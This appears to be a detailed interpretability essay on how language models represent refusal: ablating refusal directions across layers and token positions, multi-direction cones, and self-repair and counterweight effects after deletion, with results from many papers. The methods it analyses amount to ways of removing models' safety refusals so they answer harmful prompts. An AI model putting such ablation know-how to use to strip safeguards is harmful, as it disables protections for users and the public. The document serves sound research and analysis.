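A model might hold refusal in several layers, each with its own copy of the signal, or in several directions that each lead to refusal. Deleting one direction at one layer could then leave the model able to refuse, and deletion at every layer could be necessary even if no later layer restored what was deleted. The evidence for several directions is much stronger than the evidence for several layers, and it raises a problem for the usual experiment, which deletes only one direction.

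### Leaving out one layer

The July 2026 replication looked for redundancy across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its author computed a difference in means at every layer and ran three versions of the ablation on 100 harmful prompts.

| Ablation | Prompts no longer refused | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
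| The same, with layer 12 skipped | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score here measures how likely the model is to open its reply with a refusal. If it is the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues use, the three scores correspond to probabilities of about 2, 27 and 28 percent.

The author had picked layer 12 because ablation there had the strongest effect. Skipping it made no difference, so the author concluded that no single layer is necessary and that the model spreads refusal redundantly across its layers.

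The percentages are so close to 100 that they could hardly show a difference between the versions. The phrase list still flagged a few replies as refusals, but the author read the flagged replies from the first two versions and found that the model had complied in all of them, so the true figure for both was 100 percent.

A bigger problem is that the experiment tests whether the deletion at layer 12 is necessary given deletions at the other 31 layers, not whether refusal depends on layer 12. The earlier deletions have removed most of the signal before layer 12, and the deletion at layer 13 removes most of whatever has come back. The two layers' directions differ, but probably not by much. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, deleting layer 13's direction also removes 81 percent of an activation that lies along layer 12's. Skipping layer 12 therefore lets the signal through for about one layer.

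The five-layer models from the earlier sections show how little such a test can reveal. In the first, only layer 5 acts on the direction. In the second, layer 4 also compensates for a loss. In the third, layers 4 and 5 can each trigger refusal. After a deletion at layer 3 in this third model, layer 4 still writes its usual 4 units along the direction, which is enough for layer 5 to trigger refusal.

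| Model | Deletion after every layer | After every layer except 3 | After layer 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only layer 5 reads | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Layer 4 compensates | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| Layers 4 and 5 read | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

Skipping layer 3 changes nothing whether a model has redundant layers, restores the direction, or reads it in a narrow window, so a researcher who ran only this test could not tell which is true of the real model.

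The result even counts against a strong form of redundancy, in which layer 12's copy of the signal is enough to make the model refuse, because leaving that copy in place preserved almost no refusals. The scores also count against the idea that each layer holds its own version of refusal. If it did, deleting each layer's own direction should have lowered the score most, but deleting layer 12's direction at every layer lowered it much further.

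A better test of redundancy would delete the direction at only a few layers. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, did this on the same model for a different purpose. They ablated directions only from one third to two thirds of the way through the network. Ablating a single direction there was enough to suppress refusal of harmful prompts, even though about 20 layers were left untouched. Any redundancy in this model must therefore lie mostly within its middle third.

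### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it cannot show whether others would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions directly. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts.

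They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and form every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

These combinations fill a cone, which is a quarter of a plane for N = 2 and an eighth of three-dimensional space for N = 3. The paper calls it a concept cone if every direction inside it controls refusal. The weights cannot be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction pushes the model away from refusing.

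The researchers tested a cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was slower in larger models. The researchers suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions; the stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

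Ablating a single direction from a five-dimensional refusal cone often stops the model from refusing. If the directions in the cone were backups for one another, the model would still refuse after one was ablated.

A cone can arise even if only one component decides whether to refuse. Suppose this component adds up the first two entries of the stream and triggers refusal if the sum is 4 or more, and that a harmful prompt produces the activation (3, 3). The sum is 6, so the model refuses. Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Either way the sum is 3, and the model complies. Ablating a direction between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.48, −0.36), with a sum of 0.12. Ablating any direction in this two-dimensional cone stops the refusal by reducing the input to the same component.

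### Representational independence

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so ablating one leaves the strength of the other unchanged. In general, if r·v = 0, then

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

This holds only at the point where v is ablated. A later component might read v and write along r, so removing v could also weaken r downstream.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then ablated each of the two in turn while tracking the other through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. In the algebra of a single deletion, this means the change in what later blocks write is negative.

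Two orthogonal directions can therefore both stop refusal without being separate routes to it, because ablating one may work by weakening the other. To exclude this, the paper defines a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, r)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with r ablated, v)

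Here cos is cosine similarity, and the ablation applies at every layer up to l. Ablating either direction must leave the model expressing the other just as strongly, even after the indirect effects of the layers in between.

The researchers enforced this approximately by adding a penalty to the search that grew with the square of any difference between the two sides. They applied it to the first 90 percent of the layers. The directions they found are therefore only approximately independent, and they may still affect each other near the output.

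Several such directions exist, but each is much weaker than the usual difference-in-means direction. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first of them succeeded on about 36 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 78.6 percent for the difference in means. Directions found later tended to be weaker. Ablating several together worked better with each direction added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means alone, although the gains were small after that.

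By contrast, ablating several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no improvement. This is some of the best evidence against redundancy across layers, because if each layer held its own copy of refusal along its own direction, ablating several directions should have removed more copies. The vectors from different layers seem to be versions of the same signal, and the rest of refusal seems to lie along directions that the difference in means misses.

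### What one direction cannot remove

If direction v is independent of direction r, ablating r leaves v at full strength, by definition. Any refusal that depends on v therefore continues, no matter how many layers and token positions the ablation of r covers. Redundancy across directions is thus a reason to ablate more directions, not to ablate one direction at more layers. A model can also still refuse after r is ablated at every layer and token position without having restored r.

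Models differ in how much their refusals depend on other directions. Ablating one direction nearly eliminated refusals in Llama-3 8B, so any other mechanisms in that model could rarely produce a refusal on their own for those prompts.

Additional directions matter more for other kinds of refusal. Wang and colleagues told two models to refuse every request, then asked them harmless questions. Ablating the direction that controls refusal of harmful prompts did little to stop these refusals. They also looked for directions specific to this kind of refusal by comparing refusing and compliant replies to the same questions. Ablating five of these directions at once was ineffective on Llama-3.1-8B and made the replies incoherent on Qwen2.5-3B. A model can thus refuse in a way that ablating the usual direction hardly affects, though here it may be following an instruction, as it would if told to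 answer in French.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found something similar without telling the models to refuse. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. Many pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. After they ablated the direction for harmful requests at every layer, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

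### Several directions or several mechanisms

A sceptic can accept that all of these directions affect refusal and still hold that the model has only one refusal mechanism. The directions would then be different ways of controlling that mechanism.

The independence test rules out one version of this objection, in which ablating one direction works only by weakening another. Both directions could still feed the same later component. In the example, ablating either (1, 0) or (0, 1) leaves the strength of the other at 3, yet a single component takes both as input.

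A model with one refusal mechanism and two inputs could also refuse less when several directions are ablated instead of one. Suppose a more blatantly harmful prompt produces (5, 5). Ablating either direction leaves a sum of 5, so the model still refuses, while ablating both leaves 0, so it complies. The additive gains that Wollschläger and colleagues take as evidence of different aspects of refusal are therefore also consistent with a single mechanism.

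The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026). They produced three refusal vectors, one as a difference in means and two by training on example replies. They then traced each vector's circuit, the set of connections between components that carries its effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections in the later layers was enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect.

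Vectors that point in quite different directions can act through the same components. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 percent. The circuit traced for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10 percent of it.

This does not show that the same is true of the independent directions. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors at only one layer and did not choose them to be independent. They also trained two of the vectors partly on replies generated by steering with the third, which may have biased all three towards one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues have the same problem, since they optimized all their directions on the same target replies. They acknowledge that this may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

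Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, so a fairly clear next experiment would be to trace the circuits of the independent directions in that model. If these circuits overlapped as much as the other three did, the directions would probably be different ways of acting on one mechanism. If they were largely separate, the case for several mechanisms would be much stronger.

Joad and colleagues' results suggest an answer in between. Adding any of their 11 directions made the models refuse harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the direction for any single category stopped at most 14 percent of refusals in a pool of test prompts, but ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81 percent. Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a common core and that each adds features of its own.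 The result also suggests that one better-estimated direction may be enough in cases where several seem necessary.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

A post on the forum LessWrong reports, from an informal experiment on seven models, that some small models lack a single refusal direction. Deleting one direction was enough to suppress refusal in four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but did much less in Phi-3-mini and in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2.

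In the 1B model, the directions from distant layers had little in common. The author took this to mean that refusal occupies a *low-rank subspace*, one spanned by a handful of directions, and tried deleting several layers' directions together.

| Model | Compliance with best single direction | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 34% | 37% |

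These gains are too small to establish the claim. Most refusals remained in both models, so the subspace does not capture refusal either. In the 1B model, five directions did worse than three. The author also reported no comparison with deleting random sets of directions.

Cheng and colleagues did much better on the 3B model by subtracting only one vector at a single layer, which produced harmful answers to 85 percent of test prompts. Subtraction can overshoot where ablation does not, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that the LessWrong author may have found a poor direction. That author took directions only from the last token of the prompt, while Cheng and colleagues searched several positions and found their best vector at an earlier one.

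Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports the opposite trend with size. In the Qwen 3 family, removing one direction was enough for the smallest model (1.7B parameters), but it produced harmful answers to only 20 percent of prompts in the 8B model and 6 percent in the 14B model. Removing five directions raised these rates to 73 and 19 percent. Winninger did run the control with random directions, and removing up to ten of them from either the 8B or the 14B model had no effect on refusal.

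However, adding the extra directions mostly failed to make the model refuse harmless prompts, which was the other half of the test. In the 8B model, the first direction did cause refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon made the output nonsensical, and the others had almost no effect. Winninger does not settle whether the cause is a mistake in the implementation or a misunderstanding of the subspace's shape.

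The 8B result also conflicts with that of Cheng and colleagues, who subtracted one vector from the same model and got harmful answers to 83 percent of prompts. They turned off the model's written reasoning, whereas Winninger left it on, and this difference may matter more than the number of directions.

The two reports that some models need several directions are weak evidence that refusal in those models is inherently multi-dimensional. The reports disagree about whether small or large models need several directions, and in each case another group controlled refusal in one of the same models with a single vector. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are better evidence, because the extra directions improved on a single direction that already worked well.

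## Whether the direction's return is self-repair

If the refusal direction returns after being deleted, later layers may be compensating for the loss, which is self-repair, or they may only be writing what they write in any run. Deleting the direction again at later layers removes it in both cases. Most evidence about self-repair comes from ablating attention heads, neurons or whole layers, so the findings need some adapting before they apply to a direction.

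### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair in terms of logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a logit, leaving aside anything later components do with that output. If ablating an attention head changed nothing else in the model, the logit would fall by exactly the head's direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

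self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for three fifths of the loss.

The same subtraction works for a deleted direction. The final projection of the stream on r takes the place of the logit, and the projection p that the deletion removed takes the place of the direct effect. Then

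self-repair = (change in the final projection) − (−p)

This equals the total change in what later components write along r, the second of the two sums in the algebra of later writing.

In the original five-layer example, a deletion after layer 3 removes 4 units, and the final total falls from 6 to 2. Self-repair is −4 − (−4) = 0, even though the later layers add 2 units of the direction, because they write the same amount in an intact run. If layer 4 compensates, the total falls only to 4, and self-repair is −2 − (−4) = 2. The direction's return is therefore evidence of self-repair only if the later layers write more of it than they do in an intact run.

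### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gives on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the logit of the model's top answer more than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

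The late MLPs also contributed, by lowering the top answer's logit less after the ablation than they had in the intact model. The combined response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had earlier reported "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small, suspected that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that parts of a network may sometimes break during training even without dropout, which would reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

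They also left open whether later layers replace the missing features in the residual stream or only their effect on the logits. Only replacing the features would bring back a deleted refusal direction, because later layers could restore the logit of "Sorry" without writing along that direction.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average. For the same head, the amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the drop caused by the ablation, so the model predicted better without the head.

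A few neurons did much of the repairing. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP layer often compensated for 10 percent of the head's direct effect. Most such neurons had lowered the logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla did. For example, a head might add 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output might subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7, even though nothing in the model has taken over the head's function.

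### Repair by normalization

Part of the repair does not come from any component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

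The first term is positive when S′ is smaller than S, because everything left in the stream is then scaled up. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.19, even though there is no later component to compensate.

They estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because it covers only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head mattered most, and because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to deal with extreme raw ratios.

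Deleting a direction also shortens the stream. If the stream has a cosine similarity of c with r, the deletion leaves it with √(1 − c²) of its former length. For c = 0.2, that is 98 percent, so S/S′ is again about 1.02. For c = 0.5, it is 87 percent, so S/S′ is about 1.15.

Normalization alone cannot restore the refusal direction, because a projection of zero stays zero after division. But it can amplify any part of the refusal signal that lies along other directions, so a researcher who measured only how likely the model is to refuse could mistake this amplification for the direction's return.

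### Counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their view, the components that seem to compensate, which they call counterweights, were already opposing the ablated part in the intact model, and the ablation merely releases this opposition.

In the compensating version of the five-layer example, layer 4 acts as a counterweight. It in effect writes 4 units minus half its input, and this rule can stay the same in every run because it doesn't depend on detecting a loss. A genuine backup might instead write 2 units until its input had almost vanished, and then write 4.

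| Units layer 4 receives | Fixed writer | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (intact) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 (deleted) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The counterweight and the backup both write 4 units after a full deletion, so only the partial removals distinguish them. Earlier studies of self-repair did not vary the amount removed in a controlled way.

Ahmad and colleagues did, though on a task unrelated to refusal. They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and the researchers set these core neurons to a series of chosen values. They placed each value v on a common scale, the dose:

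λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

At each dose they measured how much various later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. They describe this contribution E with a straight line:

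E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the effect of the core's signal on the unit's contribution. Counterweights have a negative γ. Units with a positive γ, which pass the signal on, are called relays.

For one counterweight in Mistral-7B, own is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40, so the neuron contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and roughly nothing at −1. These contributions lie on a single line, but a researcher who compared only the first two would wrongly conclude that the neuron had compensated by 0.40 for the loss of the core's signal.

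Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers picked units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold for other units.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lay between the old ones, and a simple curve through the same three points predicted the contributions even better. The test shows that the average response is smooth, which is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. Averaging over about 500 pairs could also hide switches that happen at different doses for different statements.

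Their second test used GPT-2 Small and the circuit in which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. The circuit identifies which of two names should complete a sentence. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them as backups, so the original examples of self-repair seem to fit this account quite well.

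In the true/false experiments, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not contradict the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because they replaced the core's activation with other values, which need not shorten the stream. They say the limit does not carry over to deletions, so anyone who deletes a refusal direction still has to control for normalization.

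If counterweights are common, asking whether later layers react to a deletion is too crude. A counterweight's output changes after a deletion, so the change counts as self-repair under the usual definition. But the counterweight is following the same rule as before the deletion, and nothing about that rule suggests a mechanism for protecting refusal.

Ahmad and colleagues offer only a conjecture about refusal. If refusal partly recovers after someone deletes the direction, they expect counterweights to be responsible. They say the conjecture would be refuted if a component barely responded to the direction in the intact model and became active only after the deletion.

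### Why zero may not be neutral

Directional ablation sets the projection on r to zero, but the dose formula shows why a projection of zero may not mean that the model has no inclination to refuse.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the projection averages 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. For a harmful prompt, m is 4 and Δ is 2 − 6 = −4. Setting the projection to 0 gives a dose of

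λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2

The average harmless prompt is at −1, so the ablation pushes the activation as far beyond the harmless average as that average is from the midpoint. In this example the midpoint would be a projection of 4. Other invented averages with the same gap give different results:

| Harmful average | Harmless average | Dose when the projection is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −2 (beyond harmless) |
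| 4 | 0 | −1 (harmless) |
| 2 | −2 | 0 (midway) |
| 1 | −3 | 0.5 (still towards harmful) |

In the last row, the activation is still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one after the direction is completely deleted. If the model still refused, this could explain the refusal without restoration or a backup.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, had already made the underlying point. A linear function is zero when its input is zero, while an affine function can have a constant added to it. They argue that a model's tendency to refuse is an affine function of its activations, so researchers should measure the direction from a meaningful reference point instead of from zero. Their remedy is to delete the projection and then put back its average value on harmless prompts:

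x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ)

where μ is the mean activation on harmless prompts. In the illustration this sets the projection to 2, which is a dose of −1.

The correction made a clear difference in one of the ten models they tested, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Plain deletion made the model produce nonsense, but the corrected version left its text coherent. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that plain deletion was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. This would be expected if the harmless average were far from zero in Hermes Eagle and close to zero in Llama 2.

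Zero may be a reasonable choice for many ordinary chat models. Arditi and colleagues found that the base models they checked hardly express the refusal direction on harmless prompts. If this is also true of models after chat training, their average on harmless prompts is near zero and plain deletion gives a dose of about −1.

The choice also affects how much self-repair researchers measure. Suppose a counterweight writes 0.5 units more along r for each step down the dose scale. It would write 0.5 units more than normal at a dose of 0, 1 unit more at −1, and 1.5 units more at −2. The figure for −2 assumes the trend continues, but Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond −1. Even so, two researchers who delete the same direction in models with different harmless averages could measure quite different amounts of repair from identical counterweights.

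Marshall and colleagues intervened at one layer near the middle of each network and found that the most effective values were slightly past each of the two averages. They suggest that the direction may have been imperfect or that deletion may not fully erase the information. Restoration could also explain the result, because if later layers write some of the direction back, a researcher would have to go past the harmless average at the middle layer to end up at it.

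### The evidence on refusal

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) give the clearest comparison of deleting the direction once with deleting it many times. They measured the log-odds that Qwen2.5-7B would begin its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal.

| Deletion | Average log-odds of refusal | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 99% |
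| At layer 15, at every prompt position | −4.06 | 2% |
| At all layers | −12.64 | about 3 in a million |

Deleting the direction once, at layer 15, made an initial refusal unlikely, but deleting it at every layer lowered the log-odds by a further 8.6. Part of this gap may come from layers after 15 that write the direction again. But the full deletion also covers the layers before 15, where components may already have used the direction to write something else that promotes refusal. Deleting the direction from layer 15 to the end would help separate the two explanations. If the log-odds fell close to −12.6, later writing would be the likely cause, and if they stayed near −4, the earlier layers would be.

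Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also traced the connections through which the model writes the direction up to layer 15. When they ablated 3,000 of these, the log-odds fell to −9.7. Restoring only the projection at layer 15, one number per prompt token, brought the log-odds back to 4.1. Layer 15 therefore seems a good place to study what later components do when the signal is missing, but the tracing stops at that layer and does not show how they respond.

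There is better evidence that some of the direction would return without self-repair. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the residual stream aligns with the refusal direction in intact runs of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful prompts, alignment rose steadily up to the layer where they had measured the direction. The stream's norm also tends to grow from layer to layer, so the projection probably rises even faster. If these layers wrote the same amounts after an early deletion, much of the direction would come back. Tuomi and Zhu each tracked a different vector after erasing it, and in both cases the layers' ordinary writing seemed enough to explain its return.

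Prakash and colleagues also found the strongest hint of a real backup. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, to look for features close to the refusal direction whose deletion stopped the models from refusing. To their surprise, 77 of the features they found in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts in question.

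When the researchers left inactive features out of the deletion, many refusals came back, even though deleting an inactive feature should have no effect. They infer that deleting some features causes others, previously inactive, to activate in later layers and compensate. This kind of result would count against the counterweight account of refusal.

However, a sparse autoencoder sets a feature's activation to exactly zero when its signal is below a threshold. A gradual change in the residual stream can push the signal over that threshold and make it look as if something had switched on, so the underlying components might still be counterweights. Measuring the stream's projection on each feature's direction, instead of the feature's activation, would help settle this.

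The independence tests by Wollschläger and colleagues point the other way, since ablating one refusal direction weakened another in later layers.

### The measurement that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have compared what each later component writes along the refusal direction with and without an earlier deletion. This comparison would require no training and only a few runs per prompt.

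The comparison should cover only the prompt, or a fixed reply supplied in both runs. Otherwise the model may generate different words in each run, and the later activations will differ for that reason too.

Removing a quarter, half and three quarters of the projection as well would distinguish a counterweight from a backup.

| What later components write along r | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The same amount as in the intact run | Ordinary writing |
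| Steadily more as the deletion gets larger | Counterweights |
| More only once most of the direction is gone | Backups |
| Less than in the intact run | Relays that amplify the direction |

Components in the same model may well fall into different rows, so a researcher should look at each one before adding up their changes. A counterweight and a relay of equal strength could produce a total change of zero.

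Normalization needs a separate check because it rescales the input to every later component. Repeating the ablation with the normalization scales fixed at their values from the run without ablation would show how much of the change in later components' output is due to normalization. Subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction would show how much that output changes after any disturbance of that size.

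When the direction is deleted in an early layer, a good part of any return is probably ordinary writing by later layers, since alignment with the direction also rises in intact runs. Far less is known about deletions after the layer where the direction is strongest. Self-repair would matter most there, because if the last layers normally write little along the direction, they could restore it only by writing more than usual.

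## Why the deletion is applied at every token position

Deleting the refusal direction only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, leaves the residual streams of earlier tokens unchanged. Attention heads in later layers read those streams and can bring the direction, or the information needed to compute it, back to the last token.

### How attention brings the direction back

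An attention head at position i reads the streams at positions 1 to i, each with a weight aᵢⱼ. The weights add up to 1. Leaving out normalization, the amount that the head writes along r is

aᵢ₁ r·(Mx₁) + … + aᵢᵢ r·(Mxᵢ)

where M is a fixed matrix that determines what the head reads and which directions it writes along. Deleting r at position i changes only the last term.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens. Token 1 stands for the instruction and has 5 units along the refusal direction r and 5 along h, a perpendicular direction that represents harmfulness. Token 2 is the last token and has 5 units along r and none along h. An attention head at token 2 gives a weight of 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to token 2.

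If the head copies r, it normally writes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 units. If the experimenter deletes r only at token 2, the head still writes 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, so 4 of the 5 units removed are back one step later. Deleting r at both tokens leaves the head no r to copy.

An attention head might instead convert h into r. It would then write 4 units along r no matter how many tokens the deletion covers, and removing them would require another deletion after the head.

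An attention head might also read r and write along s, another direction that promotes refusal. If the head writes 4 units along s at token 2 after r has been deleted there, deleting r at token 2 again cannot remove them.

| Deletion of r | Copying head (r to r) | Converting head (h to r) | Translating head (r to s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 along r | 9 along r | 5 along r, 5 along s |
| Token 2, before the head | 4 along r | 4 along r | 4 along s |
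| Both tokens, before the head | 0 | 4 along r | 0 |
| Token 2, before and after the head | 0 | 0 | 4 along s |
| Both tokens, before and after the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries show what token 2's stream contains after the head writes to it. Deleting r at token 2 after every write is enough to keep r itself out of that stream. When r is deleted at every layer, the other positions matter only if some heads read r there and pass on its influence in another form. The example holds the attention weights fixed, although a deletion can change them too.

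### What the heads read

In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction, r, at the last token. These heads attend mainly to the instruction, which is good evidence that much of r at the last token depends on other positions. But attention weights don't show what information a head reads, so these heads could be copying r or converting something else into it. Deleting r at the instruction tokens alone would help to distinguish the two, because the heads would then write less of r only if they were copying it.

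*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some reason to expect conversion. The paper compares activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token. (Template tokens are the fixed markers that a chat format adds after the instruction to show that the reply comes next.) The informative prompts were those the model got wrong, either by accepting a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, their activations mostly resembled those of other prompts that were equally harmful or harmless, but by the end of the template they resembled those of prompts that the model had treated the same way.

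In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Deleting one from an activation that lies along the other leaves 99.5 percent of the activation's length. Deleting the refusal direction at the instruction would therefore hardly affect the information about harm that later heads could convert.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view with a different method in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They trained probes on what each attention block and each MLP adds to the stream, in 18 base models and their chat versions. In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to detect in the attention outputs than in the MLP outputs. They also measured how far each block shifted the model's next-word prediction from compliant openings towards refusals. By this measure, the MLPs contributed more to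 refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models.

They also changed the output of early attention blocks, which shifted the prediction. Restoring the original outputs of later MLPs undid much more of this shift than restoring those of later attention blocks. The information that moves between positions may therefore be mostly about harm, with MLPs turning it into refusal at the position that receives it.

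But a push towards the word "Sorry" is not the same as the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers to avoid ones that simply control the opening word. The eight heads they studied also write along the refusal direction without an MLP in between, so models may well use both routes.

### The instruction, the template and the reply

If the deletion skipped the instruction tokens, translating heads could still read the direction there. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, come closest to a controlled comparison of positions, although they copied activations instead of deleting a direction. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed by one word. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one position and three consecutive layers at a time.

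Across 40 pairs, copying activations had the strongest effect at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Activations at a single early position can therefore be enough to make the model refuse. But the researchers copied whole activations, including any information about the harmful word, so the later heads may have responded to that information rather than to the refusal direction.

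In an ordinary chat model, leaving out the template tokens would probably matter most, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of them. Arditi and colleagues also found their directions at these tokens. The best direction came from the last template token in nine of their 13 models, and from the first token after the instruction in both Llama 3 models.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports what happened when the researchers removed these tokens from the prompt altogether:

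| Model | Harmful requests refused with template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The template clearly contributes to refusal, although part of the drop in refusals may come from giving the models an unfamiliar format. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) reports that safety mechanisms depend on the template in a wide range of chat models. But all three models in the table refused most requests without the template, so they can also form a refusal at the end of the instruction.

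The third group is the tokens that the model generates. The model can compute the direction afresh at each of them, so if the deletion stopped at the end of the prompt, the model could begin to comply and then refuse a sentence later. Deleting the direction only in generated tokens would start too late, because the model predicts its first output token at the last prompt token, and later tokens can still attend to the unedited prompt.

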